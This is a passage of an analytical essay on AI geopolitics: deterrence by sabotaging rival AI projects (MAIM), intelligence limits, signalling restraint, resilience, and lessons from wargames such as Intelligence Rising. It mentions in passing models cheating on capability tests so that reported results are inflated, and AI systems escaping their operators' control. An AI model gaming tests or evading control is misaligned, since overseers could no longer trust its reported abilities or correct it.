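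Tests on real work also give lower results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI to calculate that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, so it isn't a direct measurement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

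These studies suggest that today's best public models have not reached human-level decision-making, despite their scores on puzzles and programming. They provide less evidence about models that companies haven't released. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that companies have more powerful models internally, and that the recent acceleration in AI progress shows up only when the internal models are counted.

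METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic illustrates the difference. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it was higher than the 1.7-fold estimate Anthropic gave with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR counted models that were not yet public. Even after 11 weeks inside the company, METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. Bloc B's spies would be unlikely to get even half as much access to a laboratory in Bloc A.

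### What Bloc B could see from outside

An intelligence service can look for several signs of a secret AI project, but each leaves out something important.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip purchases | How much computing power the project could use | What the chips are running, and new algorithms that need fewer of them |
| Power use and heat | Where the large data centres are and how busy they are | Whether they are training a new model or serving customers |
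| Staff movements | Which researchers have joined a project or stopped publishing | Whether their work has succeeded |
| Intercepted messages | What managers and officials believe about a model | Whether they are mistaken, boasting or lying for the benefit of eavesdroppers |
| Stolen files | Test results, or a model that the thief can test | Newer models, and any harness that the thief failed to steal |

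Models used only inside a company are especially hard to detect because they lack the outside customers and published independent test scores that provide evidence about a public model. From outside, a model that only designs its own successors might look like any other heavy use of a data centre.

Stolen test results can mislead too. If Bloc B intercepted a memo reporting that a model had a time horizon of 270 hours, it might think Bloc A was close to automating research. The same test runs could have produced a figure of 11 hours, and the memo might not mention cheating.

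### The observability objection

Deterrence by sabotage under MAIM depends on each state seeing what the other is doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China would often fail at this. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage the project. Or American spies might miss a powerful new Chinese model design, and China could become dominant before anyone responded.

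Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on tracking computing power, chips and data centres, when a rival's progress might come from new algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. The model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and counting DeepSeek's chips alone would have given little warning of it.

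Progress may also be too fast for intelligence services to follow. If a laboratory can make a breakthrough and use it within weeks, a rival government may have no time to confirm it. With an alarming but incomplete report, that government has to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking at once. The other side knows this and may attack first. Arnold fears that each side could convince itself to strike because it expects the other to.

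There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier AI, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. China can probably monitor its rivals more easily because security at Western laboratories is poor. American analysts can study the models Chinese companies release openly, but would find it harder to infiltrate the companies, which have close ties to the government. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that AI tools will eventually help verify what scattered projects are doing. Arnold replies that those tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

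His last concern is that the spying could itself cause a crisis. An agent who can see how advanced a model is may also be able to steal the methods behind it, so the target can't tell monitoring from theft. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to pretend it is further behind than it is. A rival that discovers the deception will trust reassuring evidence less in future.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that states would spy on each other and worry about surprises even without MAIM. They think MAIM would help by encouraging states to discuss where their limits are and to agree on verification, such as chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

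They also think the monitoring problem is less severe than Arnold suggests. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so big and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Poor security leaves the labs' information exposed to well-resourced states. Most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which they say would give rivals plenty of time to act.

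Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rival projects easier to see. But poor visibility does more damage under a policy that calls for sabotage when a rival crosses a line than under one that relies on catching up. Their argument that a rival would have months to act also holds only if the rival promptly notices that automated research has begun, and a large, hot data centre looks much the same when people are directing the research.

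Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, agrees that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice it. A jump in capability from a new algorithm could still catch China unprepared, but he thinks one would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady. With steady progress, however, China might never see a single event that clearly called for a response, because the United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time. Delaney adds that predicting what a new technology will do is much harder than spying on its development.

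### How many alarms would be true

Suppose Bloc B's analysts review 1,000 suspected projects, of which 5% are past the threshold. They flag 80% of the projects past it, but also 10% of the rest.

Fifty projects are past the threshold, and the analysts flag 40 of them. Of the other 950, they flag 95. That makes 135 alarms, of which only 40, or about 30%, are true. The general formula for the share of true alarms is

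sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of projects past the threshold, s is the share of those that the analysts catch, and f is the false-alarm rate. Most of the alarms are false because there are so many more harmless projects to be wrong about.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
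| 5% | 40 | about 48 | 46% |
| 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 1% | 40 | about 10 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 40 | about 1 | 98% |

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, Bloc B would hit 95 projects that had not crossed the threshold and 40 that had if it struck on every warning. It would miss another ten that had crossed it. For nine in ten warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.5%. The absence of a warning is more informative, since only about 1% of the projects that the analysts don't flag are past the threshold.

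Better intelligence about a rival could make an attack more likely. In the earlier model of preventive war, Bloc B did better by attacking if it thought the chance of a leap in its rival's power was above about 44%. Suppose crossing the threshold always brings such a leap. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the chance of a leap after an alarm is 30%, so Bloc B should wait. If its analysts cut the rate to 5%, the chance rises to 46%, and Bloc B should attack after every alarm, even though more than half of its attacks would be mistakes. Attacks on harmless projects would become rare only if the false-alarm rate fell much further.

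These results also depend on the assumed starting figure of 5%, and nobody knows the true figure. If only 1% of suspected projects are past the threshold, about 7% of alarms are true at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 20% are past it, 67% of alarms are true. Two analysts with the same satellite photographs could therefore disagree about whether to recommend an attack because one of them already believed superintelligence was near.

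Bloc B could wait for a second source to confirm each alarm. If that source had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 77% of the confirmed alarms would be true, though Bloc B would miss 18 of the 50 dangerous projects instead of ten. But the usual signs tend to be wrong at the same time. A new cloud service needs more chips and electricity, and probably more engineers, so all three signs could falsely suggest a dangerous project. If the second source always repeated the first one's mistakes, the share of true alarms would still be only 30%. Inspectors who could see what the chips were running would provide more independent evidence, but Bloc A would have to let them in.

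## Choosing the response: sabotage, restraint or resilience

If seven in ten of Bloc B's alarms are false, its leaders need a response that does little harm when they are wrong. They can sabotage the suspicious project, threaten to bomb it, or protect their own country better so that Bloc A's progress frightens them less. Bloc A can also try to convince them that it won't abuse its lead.

### How MAIM would work

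Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a superintelligence project threatens other states whether or not its owner stays in control, because the owner might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control and endanger everyone. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project. If every government knows this, none should expect to complete a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Unlike a nuclear power, which threatens to retaliate after an attack, a state practising MAIM would act before its rival's project succeeded. They liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

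The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert interference with a project to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that each step gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether a mild attack was enough before trying a worse one. The essay was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

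MAIM is stable only if states stay vulnerable to each other. Its proponents want governments to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, keep data centres away from cities and give rivals some view of what happens inside them. They also want states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed. Delaney argues that a government that wanted MAIM to succeed would therefore stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that its rivals could watch its projects and would have an alternative to missiles.

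Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents say more cautiously that they "expect it will become the default regime" as nations recognise the possibility. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because governments treat training a model as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as unacceptable, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

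Delaney has put rough numbers on the prediction. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60% likely to respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If such attacks happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these three guesses gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would restrain the United States.

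### What would trigger an attack

Wildeford and Delaney see no event in AI development that is as hard to mistake as a nuclear launch, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Abecassis adds that companies can get closer to automated AI research without aiming at it, because a model built to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they often find ways to extend them after training.

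Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion. A state would cross it by having a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. Even these defenders of MAIM don't want to tie sabotage to the AGI milestone, since they concede that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vacuous to influence a rival.

They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a blackout is a distinct event that both sides would recognise, while automated research could spread through a company a few percent at a time. Delaney offers a closer parallel in which nobody knows exactly what a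 Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew its incursions would go unpunished.

Abecassis finds the plan circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspectors, but without inspectors Bloc B can't tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary spying and add inspections later. That removes the circularity, but states would then make their first threats when their information was worst.

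He proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could see these more easily and would have longer to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence. But a limit on chips would also delay useful AI, and most projects that crossed it would be harmless.

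### Whether sabotage would stop a project

An attacker who wants more than a short delay has to damage a project's hardware. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's uranium programme. Abecassis cites an estimate that it affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread among different operators and vary in design, and the owners could cut the power before an attack got far. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, covert sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but stopped neither, though he admits the sample is small.

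Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that MAIM would deter a rival even if the rival believed the threat. The rival would lose its programme whether it halted or was sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to keep it.

A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Suppose completing the project is worth V to Bloc A, sabotage has a probability s of stopping it, and a successful attack does extra harm x beyond the loss of the project. Halting is worth zero, and carrying on is worth

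(1 − s)V − sx

Bloc A halts only if x is greater than V(1 − s)/s, where x is the extra harm from the attack, V is what Bloc A hoped to gain, and s is the probability that sabotage works. If sabotage has an even chance of working, the extra harm must exceed everything Bloc A hoped to gain. If sabotage works 90% of the time, the harm need only exceed a ninth of that. If the attack does no extra harm, Bloc A carries on unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

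Bloc B could therefore try to make sabotage almost certain to work, which Abecassis thinks neither country can do. Or it could threaten to hurt Bloc A in other ways, but he warns that threats of punishment are more likely to cause escalation than threats to make a project fail.

Bloc B could also offer Bloc A a deal to stop. Suppose V is 100 and sabotage has an even chance of working but does no extra harm. Carrying on is then worth 50 to Bloc A, so it should accept any deal worth more than 50. Without the threat, a deal would have to be worth more than 100. Sabotage that can't stop a project on its own can still reduce what Bloc B has to offer, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that deterrence could lead to cooperation. Delaney suggests a possible deal: a China worried enough to attack would probably also limit its own AI if the United States slowed down.

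Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Repeated attacks and the cost of defending against them would slow the state's project. Threats aimed at a recursion might push the state towards safer methods. If the state kept strengthening its defences while refusing to talk, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence. This point is doubtful, because a state that only feared sabotage would strengthen its defences too.

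### The race to get out of range

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr restates another objection he made with Rehman and Mueller. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack, so the threat of sabotage might encourage Bloc A to hurry.

Suppose Bloc A needs 12 months before it can defend its project. Bloc B needs four months to confirm that automated research has begun and three more to prepare its attack, so it has five months to spare. If Bloc A works twice as fast, it will be able to defend the project in six months, a month before Bloc B is ready to attack. Bloc B could then attack in time only by acting on weaker evidence. Rehman and his co-authors feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

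Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take enough time and effort to slow it down. That is fair, but it doesn't remove the incentive to hurry. Delaney adds that if progress is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to threaten China, in which case sabotage would have no purpose.

The attacker also has to expect a response. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation and that an anonymous attack deters as well as an open one.

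Anonymity does protect an attacker, but it conflicts with another of their arguments, that early attacks can show a rival it has crossed a line. If Bloc A's cooling system fails for no known reason, its engineers will just repair it. Even if they find evidence of sabotage, they may not learn which country objected or what it objected to.

For MAIM to succeed, Bloc B has to spot the right project in time, delay it for long enough to matter and avoid a wider war. Failure could be obvious, for example if Bloc A launched a retaliatory attack or restarted the project within weeks. It could also go unnoticed for years if Bloc A moved its best work to a site Bloc B didn't know about.

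### Threatening open attack

Some proposals go straight to the threat of military force. In 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI. Abecassis quotes his condition that the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The threat would enforce an agreed limit, and a country could avoid attack by staying within it.

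In a 2026 report, Stokes proposed that the United States plan strikes on Chinese data centres. Planning a strike doesn't commit a government to carrying it out. Delaney also lists contingency war plans among the steps a supporter of MAIM might take, so that leaders who suddenly decided to halt a rival's project wouldn't have to improvise. But a plan can't deter a rival while it stays secret, and if it becomes public, the rival has a reason to put its data centres underground before the plan is needed.

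In March 2026 Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf as part of a wider war, not in response to an AI threshold. The attacks are evidence that a country with far weaker forces than China or the United States can hit data centres. They are little help in predicting whether China or the United States would attack the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons and the Gulf states do not.

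An open threat can work only if the rival believes that the attacker would risk war and could destroy enough of the project to make an attack worthwhile. The rival may be hard to convince. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, so American leaders might mistake a real threat for a bluff. They would then carry on with the project, and the attacker would have to choose between starting a war and losing its credibility.

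### Persuading a rival that it is safe

Bloc A could instead try to remove Bloc B's reason for attacking. Patell and Guest call this a strategy of restraint. The leading state, in their case the United States, would show that it will not threaten other countries' survival even if its AI makes that easy. They call such a threat "trampling".

Patell and Guest identify two ways in which powerful AI makes a rising state's promises even harder to believe. A penalty that looks severe today might look trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. And even if today's leaders are sincere, others may replace them, or the prospect of overwhelming power may change their minds.

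Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's work on signalling to find out what kind of promise could survive this. Suppose an aggressive government would gain V by trampling its rivals, but has publicly promised not to and would suffer a penalty of m for breaking that promise. Trampling is then worth V − m and keeping the promise is worth zero, so the government keeps its promise only if m is at least V. If V is 100 and m is 30, it still gains 70 by breaking its word.

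Now suppose the government pays m at the start to show good faith and never gets it back. Trampling is then worth V − m and restraint is worth −m. Because m is subtracted from both, it doesn't affect the choice. An aggressive government would willingly pay it to gain time, so Patell and Guest think such gestures are poorly suited to the problem.

Loss of reputation is a penalty of the first kind, but it is probably too small. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country needs foreign goodwill less. Patell and Guest see more promise in losses that a state accepts upfront and recovers by behaving well. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise to a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

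This arrangement may not work, because a country enriched by AI might not mind losing the chips, or might take them back by force. Other measures have different weaknesses.

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular diplomacy | Gives fresh evidence of American aims as leaders change | Talk is cheap |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | Makes models more likely to refuse to help with trampling | Developers can't yet make models follow such documents reliably |
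| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Suggests that the people in charge don't want dominance | Power may change them, or others may replace them |
| More congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes | Makes hidden AI weapons less likely | Announcing it may suggest that such weapons are on the way |
| Requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Creates a chance for Congress to object | A strike by machines might fall outside the legal definition of armed conflict |
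| "Active shields", weapons that work only against an aggressor | Prevents their use in a first strike | Either side might trick the weapon, and the owner could build others without the limit |
| Automatic penalties, such as cutting power to military data centres after a first strike | Punishes trampling without anyone having to decide to | A false signal could disable the owner's defences |

The last two measures depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. A simpler limit, such as making a missile shut down if it enters a particular country's airspace, would be easier to build because the missile only has to determine its location.

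In principle, a state could reassure its rivals completely by making trampling impossible, perhaps by building only AI systems that cannot design new weapons or that always refuse to. Rivals would need proof that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. Even then, a system with no skill at weapons design might make scientific discoveries that led to weapons, or help to build a successor without the limits.

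Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure would be enough, but that several layered measures might be. If adversaries were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and intended to use it against them, even layered measures would probably not reassure them fully. Real governments are less certain. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States would gain it or use it against them.

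In the earlier model, Bloc B attacks if it puts the chance of disaster above about 44%. Suppose it thinks a decisive advantage is 80% likely to be possible, that Bloc A is 90% likely to get it first, and that Bloc A would then be 80% likely to use it. Multiplying these gives a 58% chance of disaster, so Bloc B attacks. If measures of restraint cut the chance that Bloc A would use its advantage to 50%, the chance of disaster falls to 36% and Bloc B waits. But the measures might also convince Bloc B that Bloc A has seen something alarming in its laboratories. If Bloc B then thought a decisive advantage was 95% likely to be possible, the chance of disaster would be 43%, just below the threshold for attack.

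Hendrycks and Khoja don't think promises would work, and say that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. Delaney also finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States after it had gained a decisive advantage. But he argues that the temptation to break one might be smaller than it looks, because in subduing China the United States could lose trade and be distracted from its own rapid growth, and a few surviving Chinese warheads could destroy American cities. In the signalling model, this lowers V, so a smaller penalty would make the promise believable.

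Restraint fails if the rival doesn't believe in it, and the leading state may not learn of the rival's doubts until the rival attacks. Regular talks could reveal them earlier. The rival should worry if the leading state removes the limits from its models' instructions or exempts a weapons programme from oversight.

### Surviving whatever happens

A state can also prepare for advanced AI without trying to control who builds it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A nuclear force that can ride out an attack can still retaliate afterward, so its owner doesn't have to fire at the first warning, and an enemy gains little by striking first.

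Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and to leave future leaders with as many options as possible. They don't offer these measures as a way to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

Mazarr's proposal is broader. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and reach some fields long before others, so he doubts that any single moment will give one country control over the others. He worries more about separate dangers that accumulate, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, a cyberattack on vital infrastructure or an AI system that escapes control.

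He calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might cooperate against dangers that both fear. The United States would also watch Chinese AI closely and keep investing in its own so that it never fell far behind. The strategy centres on resilience, which includes dispersing and defending data centres, greatly strengthening cybersecurity, and training people to keep essential services running during a disruption. The United States would also keep the ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a surprise attack.

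Mazarr and the defenders of MAIM therefore disagree about whether a government should protect its data centres. Mazarr wants to hide some and harden others, so that nobody is tempted to attack them. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to stay visible and vulnerable, and might take heavy protection as a sign of a bid for dominance. If the United States followed Mazarr's plan and China interpreted it that way, the defences could provoke the attack they were meant to prevent.

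Hiding data centres also undermines the part of Mazarr's strategy that relies on good intelligence, because if both countries concealed their AI projects, each would know less about the other. He accepts that leaders could act dangerously if they came to believe in a sudden and decisive leap, but when he wrote, he thought neither government believed this.

Resilience has benefits even if no rival attacks. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) finds that when countries compete in a world where AI accidents are normal, modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive ones. Suppose two countries have equally large economies that would each grow by 4% a year without accidents. If accidents reduce one country's annual growth by one percentage point and the other's by three, the first country's economy will be about 48% larger than the second's after 20 years.

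Resilience doesn't stop a rival from pulling ahead. If progress is gradual, Bloc B can adjust its defences as new threats appear. If Bloc A's capability leaps 64-fold, Bloc B may face weapons it didn't anticipate, and its safety would depend mainly on its nuclear deterrent. Smaller failures would be easier to see. A single cyberattack might shut down hospitals for weeks, or an exercise might show that a supposedly independent backup relied on the same power station as the original.

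### Which responses need a sharp threshold

| Response | Needs a sharp threshold? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild sabotage as a warning | No | The attacker can increase the pressure as its worry grows |
| Sabotage to stop a project | Partly | Some vagueness can deter, but the rival has to know which activity to avoid |
| Open military attack | Yes | A rival can't avoid a line it can't see, and a mistake could start a war |
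| Enforced limits on chips or data centres | Yes | Inspectors need something to count |
| Diplomacy and oversight of weapons | No | They concern how a state uses its AI, whatever the AI's level |
| Assets held abroad | Only if their return depends on AI progress | A state could leave chips abroad indefinitely and still use them |
| Active shields and automatic penalties | Yes, but for aggression and not for AI ability | The mechanism has to recognise an attack |
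| Keeping pace with a rival's AI | No | The size of the gap matters more than any particular level |
| Resilience | No | Defences and backups are useful at every level of AI |

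## What players do near the threshold in strategy games

No government has yet had to choose among these responses while a rival was plainly about to build AI that could dominate it, so researchers have watched how people act in simulations of that situation. In one simulation, the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies racing to build more advanced systems.

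### How Intelligence Rising works

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes the game's early years. At first, players chose their own roles and could try anything, and the facilitator decided what happened. The designers later added fixed roles and rules. One version had eight players: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the Chinese company Tencent. The game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list the same two countries and two companies as playable actors.

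A round goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team chooses some public actions, such as a new regulation, and some secret ones, such as spying.
3. Teams that do AI research divide their limited "talent" between new technologies and products based on the technologies they already have.
4. The players roll dice to find out whether the research succeeds, with one die for each unit of talent on a project.
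5. The facilitator decides how the other actions turn out and describes the new state of the world.

Teams research technologies along a tree and have to complete earlier ones before starting on later ones. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes two lanes in the tree, one for language and one for learning to act in complex environments. The fourth and last level has two "radically transformative" systems, and the game usually ends when a team builds one. In one game whose players published their recollections, these systems were AGI and comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of specialised AI systems that together can do what an AGI could.

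The dice make sabotage attractive. Suppose a team rolls one die per unit of talent, each die has a one-in-six chance of success, and a project needs only one success. A team with five units has a 60% chance of finishing in a given round, and an attack that leaves it with one unit reduces that chance to 17%. A player can therefore estimate fairly well how much an attack would achieve, which a real government could not.

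In the same published game, a team could also win without reaching the last level by staying three points ahead of every other team for one round in military power, cyber power, soft power or budget. Every player knew that the rules included two forms of decisive strategic advantage.

### What happened near the last level

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games that facilitators ran between 2020 and 2024. In "quite a few" of them, teams that were behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers say that concern about governments using force in this way has grown. They also warn that companies in the game tend to stress safety to governments while giving it less priority internally.

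Several teams often reached the last level together. This counts against the dominance doctrine, which holds that one side will pull ahead. A runner-up that attacks in such a game may be starting a war to prevent a lead that would have disappeared anyway, though it can't know this when it attacks. The designers' choices about dice and talent probably affect how often teams finish together.

The facilitators also report that no team delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns. A team might have reason not to delay even if it took the danger seriously. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of being safe if the team deploys it now and a 90% chance if it waits a round. The team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.2 and a disaster at 0.

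Deploying now is worth 0.7. If there is an even chance that the rival will deploy a 70%-safe system in the meantime, waiting is worth

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.52

The team deploys now. It would wait only if it thought the rival had less than about a 26% chance of deploying first. A team that cared only about safety, and valued a rival's safe victory as highly as its own, would wait because its payoff from waiting would be 0.8.

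Avin and colleagues found in their early games that almost all players pursued ever more advanced technologies with all the resources they could spare, even when the value of the next advance was unclear and earlier ones had already caused trouble. Players reached safety agreements more easily when they started cooperating early or recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous system close to completion. A system near the threshold could therefore bring teams together as well as provoke an attack. Which of these happens presumably depends largely on whether the other teams are more afraid of the system itself or of its owner.

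Players can also cause a crisis well before anyone reaches the last level. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The link between export controls and an invasion was the moderator's judgement.

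### When Alphabet researched human-level decision-making

According to published recollections of the online game with the three-point rule, the Alphabet team researched "Agentive Human-level Decision Making", which left it one successful roll away from AGI. The text of Avin and colleagues' paper does not mention a technology called human-level decision-making.

The game had begun with six years of negotiation in game time, after which the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent agreed to stop most research into new AI capabilities and work on safety. Each government would police its own company. The agreement had no arbiter. Companies that the facilitator controlled carried on with their research because they had not signed it.

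Meanwhile, China used secret actions to build up its cyber power until it was close to winning under the three-point rule. The American players decided to let Alphabet break the agreement, but only for research into autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet's player saw a chance to pursue transformative AI. The player reasoned that other companies might build it anyway, and that it had better be Alphabet because it had the most talent and had done the most safety research. The player wanted to do the research in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, so announced it to everyone.

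China attacked immediately, spending three points of military power on Alphabet and seven points of cyber power on damaging the company's servers and blocking an American response. The attack included conventional strikes on Alphabet's headquarters in California and left the company with one unit of talent. The roll for AGI failed.

The accounts differ slightly on the order of what came next. The American players tried to submit to a Chinese-led coalition, but the facilitator gave this a low chance of success and the dice roll failed. The American president then used nuclear weapons against Chinese technology companies and cyber forces. China's cyber power survived because it was already spread around the world, and it gave China a decisive advantage. China spent years checking its safety procedures, then deployed CAIS successfully and used it to establish its rule over the world.

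This case is the closest match to the threshold in any of the games, since a rival went to war within minutes of learning that a company had reached human-level decision-making. But China's player had several motives. The player had set out to outmanoeuvre the Americans and later said that attacking Alphabet was also a way to weaken the United States. Alphabet's breach of the agreement provided a justification that other countries would find hard to dispute.

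The facilitator also influenced the attack. China's player had at first considered only anonymous cyberattacks, but the facilitator said in a private call that other countries would condone military force. A real Chinese government could not count on that, and would expect a nuclear response to bombing California. In terms of the earlier model, the facilitator had reduced the harm China expected from war just before China decided whether to start one.

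Alphabet's player was shocked by the speed of the attack, partly because other companies had done capability research without reprisals. Alphabet's project was different because everyone could see it and knew from the rules where it led. China's player thought it would be much less obvious in real life that Alphabet was working on something that would let it take over the world. Bloc B's analysts, working from satellite photographs and intercepted memos, would not have been certain where such a project led.

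China's long safety check looks like an exception to the finding that no team delayed deployment for safety. China ran the check after it had won, when it had no rival left to race and little to lose by waiting. Ross Gruetzemacher, the lead author of the later study, facilitated this game. Either the study's finding covers only teams still in competition, or the facilitators' general impressions leave out some of what happened in particular games.

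One of the American players was disturbed by how quickly the agreement collapsed. The United States had about two minutes in which it might have stopped Alphabet, but it had already used both its actions for the round. The player also realised that anyone who cared enough about human survival should hardly mind which team won, but felt unable to act on this in a game meant to be competitive. The players might have behaved differently if the game had offered everyone a prize for the world surviving.

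### Losing access, and running out of time

The urge to strike also appears in exercises where teams don't compete to win. RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers 26 games that the institute ran between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios about advanced AI. Players had to work out immediate and longer-term responses to a crisis.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions of one scenario, "Cyber Surprise". RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security. They learned that China had developed LING MAO, an AI system that automates software work such as finding and repairing flaws in code. As China patched its networks, American spies began to lose access to them. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecoms companies, and disrupted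 Taiwan. The evidence pointed to China but wasn't conclusive.

Many players wanted to sabotage the system, or exploit the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others suggested stealing the model. Several called the situation "use it or lose it", because they feared a permanent shift in power and thought this could justify risking retaliation. They argued this even though they knew little about what LING MAO could do or how advanced American models were, and did not know whether the attacks came from China, an AI system out of its operators' control or somebody else.

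These players had more relevant experience than most people who play Intelligence Rising, and LING MAO fell far short of a general human-level system. That suggests a narrow capability can be alarming enough to provoke escalation if it threatens to remove a rival's existing options. But the players were responding to both a Chinese breakthrough and attacks on the American economy, and a government might retaliate for the attacks even if no AI were involved. Nobody played the Chinese leadership either, so a player who recommended sabotage didn't have to face an angry opponent.

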